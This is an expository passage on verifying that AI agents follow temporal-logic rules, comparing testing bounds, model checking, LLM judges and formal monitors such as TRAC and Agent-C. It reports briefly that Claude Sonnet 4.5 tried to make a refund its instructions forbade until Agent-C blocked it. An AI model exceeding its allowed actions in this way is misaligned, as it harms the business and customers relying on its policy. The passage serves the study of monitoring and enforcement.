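After 300 runs without a violation, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. The upper limit after n such runs is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation.

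This holds only for runs with the same policy, kinds of map and run length as those in the test. If a tester draws a new random formula for each run, the result bounds only the average violation rate across formulas, so an agent could still fail every time on a formula that comes up once in 200 draws.

The calculation doesn't require a formula, since a person could watch 300 runs and compare each with the sentence "never step on a nail". But if the person misses half of the violations, a clean record shows only that the true violation rate is below about 2%. People get tired and can lose track of an event from 500 steps ago, so a monitor has the advantage if its labels are reliable.

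If someone has an exact model of the environment, a program can calculate the satisfaction probability instead of estimating it. This is called probabilistic model checking. Once the policy π is fixed, the product MDP has no choices left, only transition probabilities. The program finds the regions that the agent can never leave and checks whether accepting states keep recurring there. It assigns probability 1 to regions where they do and 0 to the others. For every other pair of environment state s and automaton state q, the satisfaction probability x satisfies

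x(s, q) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s, q)) x(s′, q′),

where the sum covers every possible next state s′, and q′ is the automaton state that follows. Solving these equations gives the answer for every starting point.

This works for neural policies too. On the 25 × 50 grid with a four-state automaton, the program looks up the network's action for each of the 5,000 pairs of grid cell and automaton state, then solves at most 5,000 linear equations. A robot with continuous joint angles and a camera has no finite list of states to go through.

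Exact calculation can reveal failures that sampling misses. On the circuit from an earlier section, the agent hits a nail once in 10,000 laps on average. A test with 300 runs of 10 laps has a 74% chance of finding no violation (0.9999^3000 ≈ 0.74). Model checking gives G ¬nail ("never hit a nail") a satisfaction probability of 0, because the agent will eventually hit the nail, but it gives "no nail in 10 laps" a probability of 99.9%. The person has to decide which formula describes the job. Both results are correct only for the model and may not hold if the real floor is more slippery.

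### A policy can receive a formula and still break it

For an agent such as LTL2Action, the formula is only an input to a neural network. Penalties during training make violations less likely, but the agent can still choose forbidden actions, which a shield would remove from its options.

Guo and colleagues measured how often agents broke the formula separately from how often they ran out of time. The table shows the highest violation rate for any formula in each group. Each rate comes from 500 runs, 100 for each of five trained agents. The finite tasks are those from the earlier comparison of DeepLTL and GenZ-LTL.

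| Formulas | LTL2Action | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld, from DeepLTL's tests | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| LetterWorld, longer | 47% | 3% | 0% |
| LetterWorld, unending | not applicable | 9% | 0% |
| ZoneEnv, from DeepLTL's tests | 38% | 9% | 2% |
| ZoneEnv, longer | 49% | 12% | 1% |
| ZoneEnv, unending | not applicable | 39% | 7% |

All of these agents received an exact formula and perfect labels. The large differences between them come from the training method, so the exactness of the formula doesn't predict how well an agent obeys it. A trained agent with no violations in its 100 runs could still have a violation rate of almost 3%.

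The distinction between violations and timeouts also matters. On one of the longer ZoneEnv formulas, LTL2Action succeeded in 17% of runs and broke the formula in 1%. On another, it succeeded in 8% and broke the formula in 49%. Both success rates are low, but the second result is much worse if a violation means driving into something.

### What English does better

English has an open vocabulary. A language model can usually interpret a request to fold a towel, while most LTL agents are limited to the propositions they were trained on.

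People also leave common sense unstated when they give instructions in English. Someone who says "never step on a nail" would presumably want the robot to avoid broken glass as well. The formula G ¬nail allows the robot to step on glass, and a monitor would report no violation. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that formulas may leave out much of what matters in a social rule, and that a company could deploy an unsafe system because it trusts its monitor too much.

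Corrections are also easier in plain language. A person can say "no, the other door", while someone using LTL may need to define a new proposition and build a detector for it.

English instructions can also be checked, because language models can judge whether an agent complied. Weng and colleagues tested four small models and one frontier model, GPT-5.6-sol, as judges of agent safety. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly using the policy.

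The small models also reacted to changes that should not have mattered. Moving an exception to the front of the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rate at which they changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. GPT-5.6-sol showed no such effect, so sensitivity to wording may mostly affect smaller models, although this result comes from only one frontier judge on 200 cases.

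Weng and colleagues rate GPT-5.6-sol as "fragile", partly because 31% of its changed verdicts were on clear cases with equivalent policies. But two runs of the same prompt gave different verdicts 6.3% of the time, and rewording changed verdicts no more often than that, so ordinary inconsistency could explain these changes. A formal monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace, but it could not replace these judges, because "is this behaviour safe?" is not a question about the order of a few known events.

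### Agents that read instructions and agents that track formulas

*Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (Tuli, Li and colleagues, 2022) made an early direct comparison using text-based cooking games. It studied GATA, then a leading reinforcement learning agent for such games. The games include instructions to read a cookbook and follow its recipe. GATA opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games, and removing the instructions hardly affected its performance. Forcing it to read the recipe did not improve its performance.

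They then built a version that receives instructions in LTL. A hand-written program turns the recipe into a formula such as F apple_taken ∧ F meal_ready ∧ F meal_eaten, and progression removes each step once the agent completes it. This version scored higher and finished more games, although both versions struggled when they had to find their way between rooms. Without progression, the LTL agent did worse than GATA, so the improvement depended on keeping track of the remaining steps.

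The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formal language. The LTL agent also earned an extra point for completing each instruction and lost one for violating it, and a violation ended the game. GATA received no reward for opening the cookbook. The test with forced reading suggests that GATA's problem went beyond missing the recipe, but a fairer comparison would give both agents the same extra rewards.

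The result is mainly of historical interest, since current language models can read a recipe. Even in 2022, the largest GPT-3 model, given six examples, translated 93.2% of 234 game texts into exactly the right formula, though a smaller GPT-3 model got all of them wrong.

### Adding formal rules to agents instructed in English

More recent systems give a language model its instructions in English and check its actions against formal rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Agent-C. Its rules use a purpose-built language instead of LTL, but many concern the sequence of actions, such as "confirm the customer's identity before looking up an order". The rules can also compare data, for example to check that the order belongs to that customer.

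Agent-C checks each action the model proposes before allowing it to take effect. If the action would break a rule, the model has to propose another. In one test, a customer insisted on a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund, even though its English instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, the agent refused and referred the customer to a human.

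The tests covered customer service for a shop and an airline. The table shows how often the agents followed the policy and how often they completed the task while following it.

| Agent | Followed the policy | Completed the task within the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, English only | 77.4% | 71.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C | 100% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5, English only | 83.7% | 66.1% |
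| GPT-5 with Agent-C | 100% | 70.6% |

With open-weight models, average compliance was 38% without protection, 74% with a language model as guard, and 100% with Agent-C. The 100% scores follow from the design, because Agent-C blocks every action that would break its rules. They don't show that the rules capture everything the English policy was meant to cover. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative because it shows that the rules didn't achieve compliance by making the agents useless.

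Alamdari and colleagues used their monitor to predict violations. The agents received the rules in English at every step. The monitor sampled possible continuations over the next three steps, and if a violation seemed likely, the system chose the best of five alternative actions, reminded the agent in English of the rule at risk, or handed the decision to a copy of the model instructed only to obey the rules. For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations without a large loss in task performance. This approach makes violations rarer but, unlike Agent-C, doesn't rule them out.

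### Monitors against language-model judges

The same researchers also compared two ways of finding violations in logs of agents that delivered packages, cooked or did simple science experiments. In one, a language model read the log and the English rules and reported every violation. In the other, a language model only decided which propositions were true at each step, and TRAC applied the formulas.

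TRAC did best overall. Even with a small model supplying the labels, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges, although the labels were right only 77% to 79% of the time in the delivery task.

Giving the judges correct labels for every step didn't reliably help them, which suggests that their main difficulty was keeping track of events over time. A second experiment tested this with artificial logs and the rule "A happens, and later B happens", which has the same form as F(key ∧ X F door). Smaller models began to make more mistakes when A and B were about 10 steps apart, and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models handled this rule well with gaps up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when a rule had 16 alternative sequences of events.

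The comparison on agent logs favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from the same monitor with perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule differently was counted as wrong, even though the monitor's interpretation isn't always the natural one. This version of TRAC restarts with the original formula after each violation. Under the rule "visit the key at most once", it would report the second and fourth separate visits but not the third, which it would treat as the first. Most people would say that the third visit breaks the rule too.

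Newer models may also track events better than the ones tested, which were from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The artificial logs are stronger evidence of a real weakness because their rules leave little room for interpretation.

Alamdari and colleagues also added the LTL formula to the judge's prompt, but this didn't reliably improve its accuracy. A formula's advantage therefore comes from running an exact procedure on it, which a judge that only reads it doesn't do. The judges in these experiments had no tools. A current model that can write and run code could translate the English rule into a formula and build a monitor for it, and the main risk would be a mistranslation.
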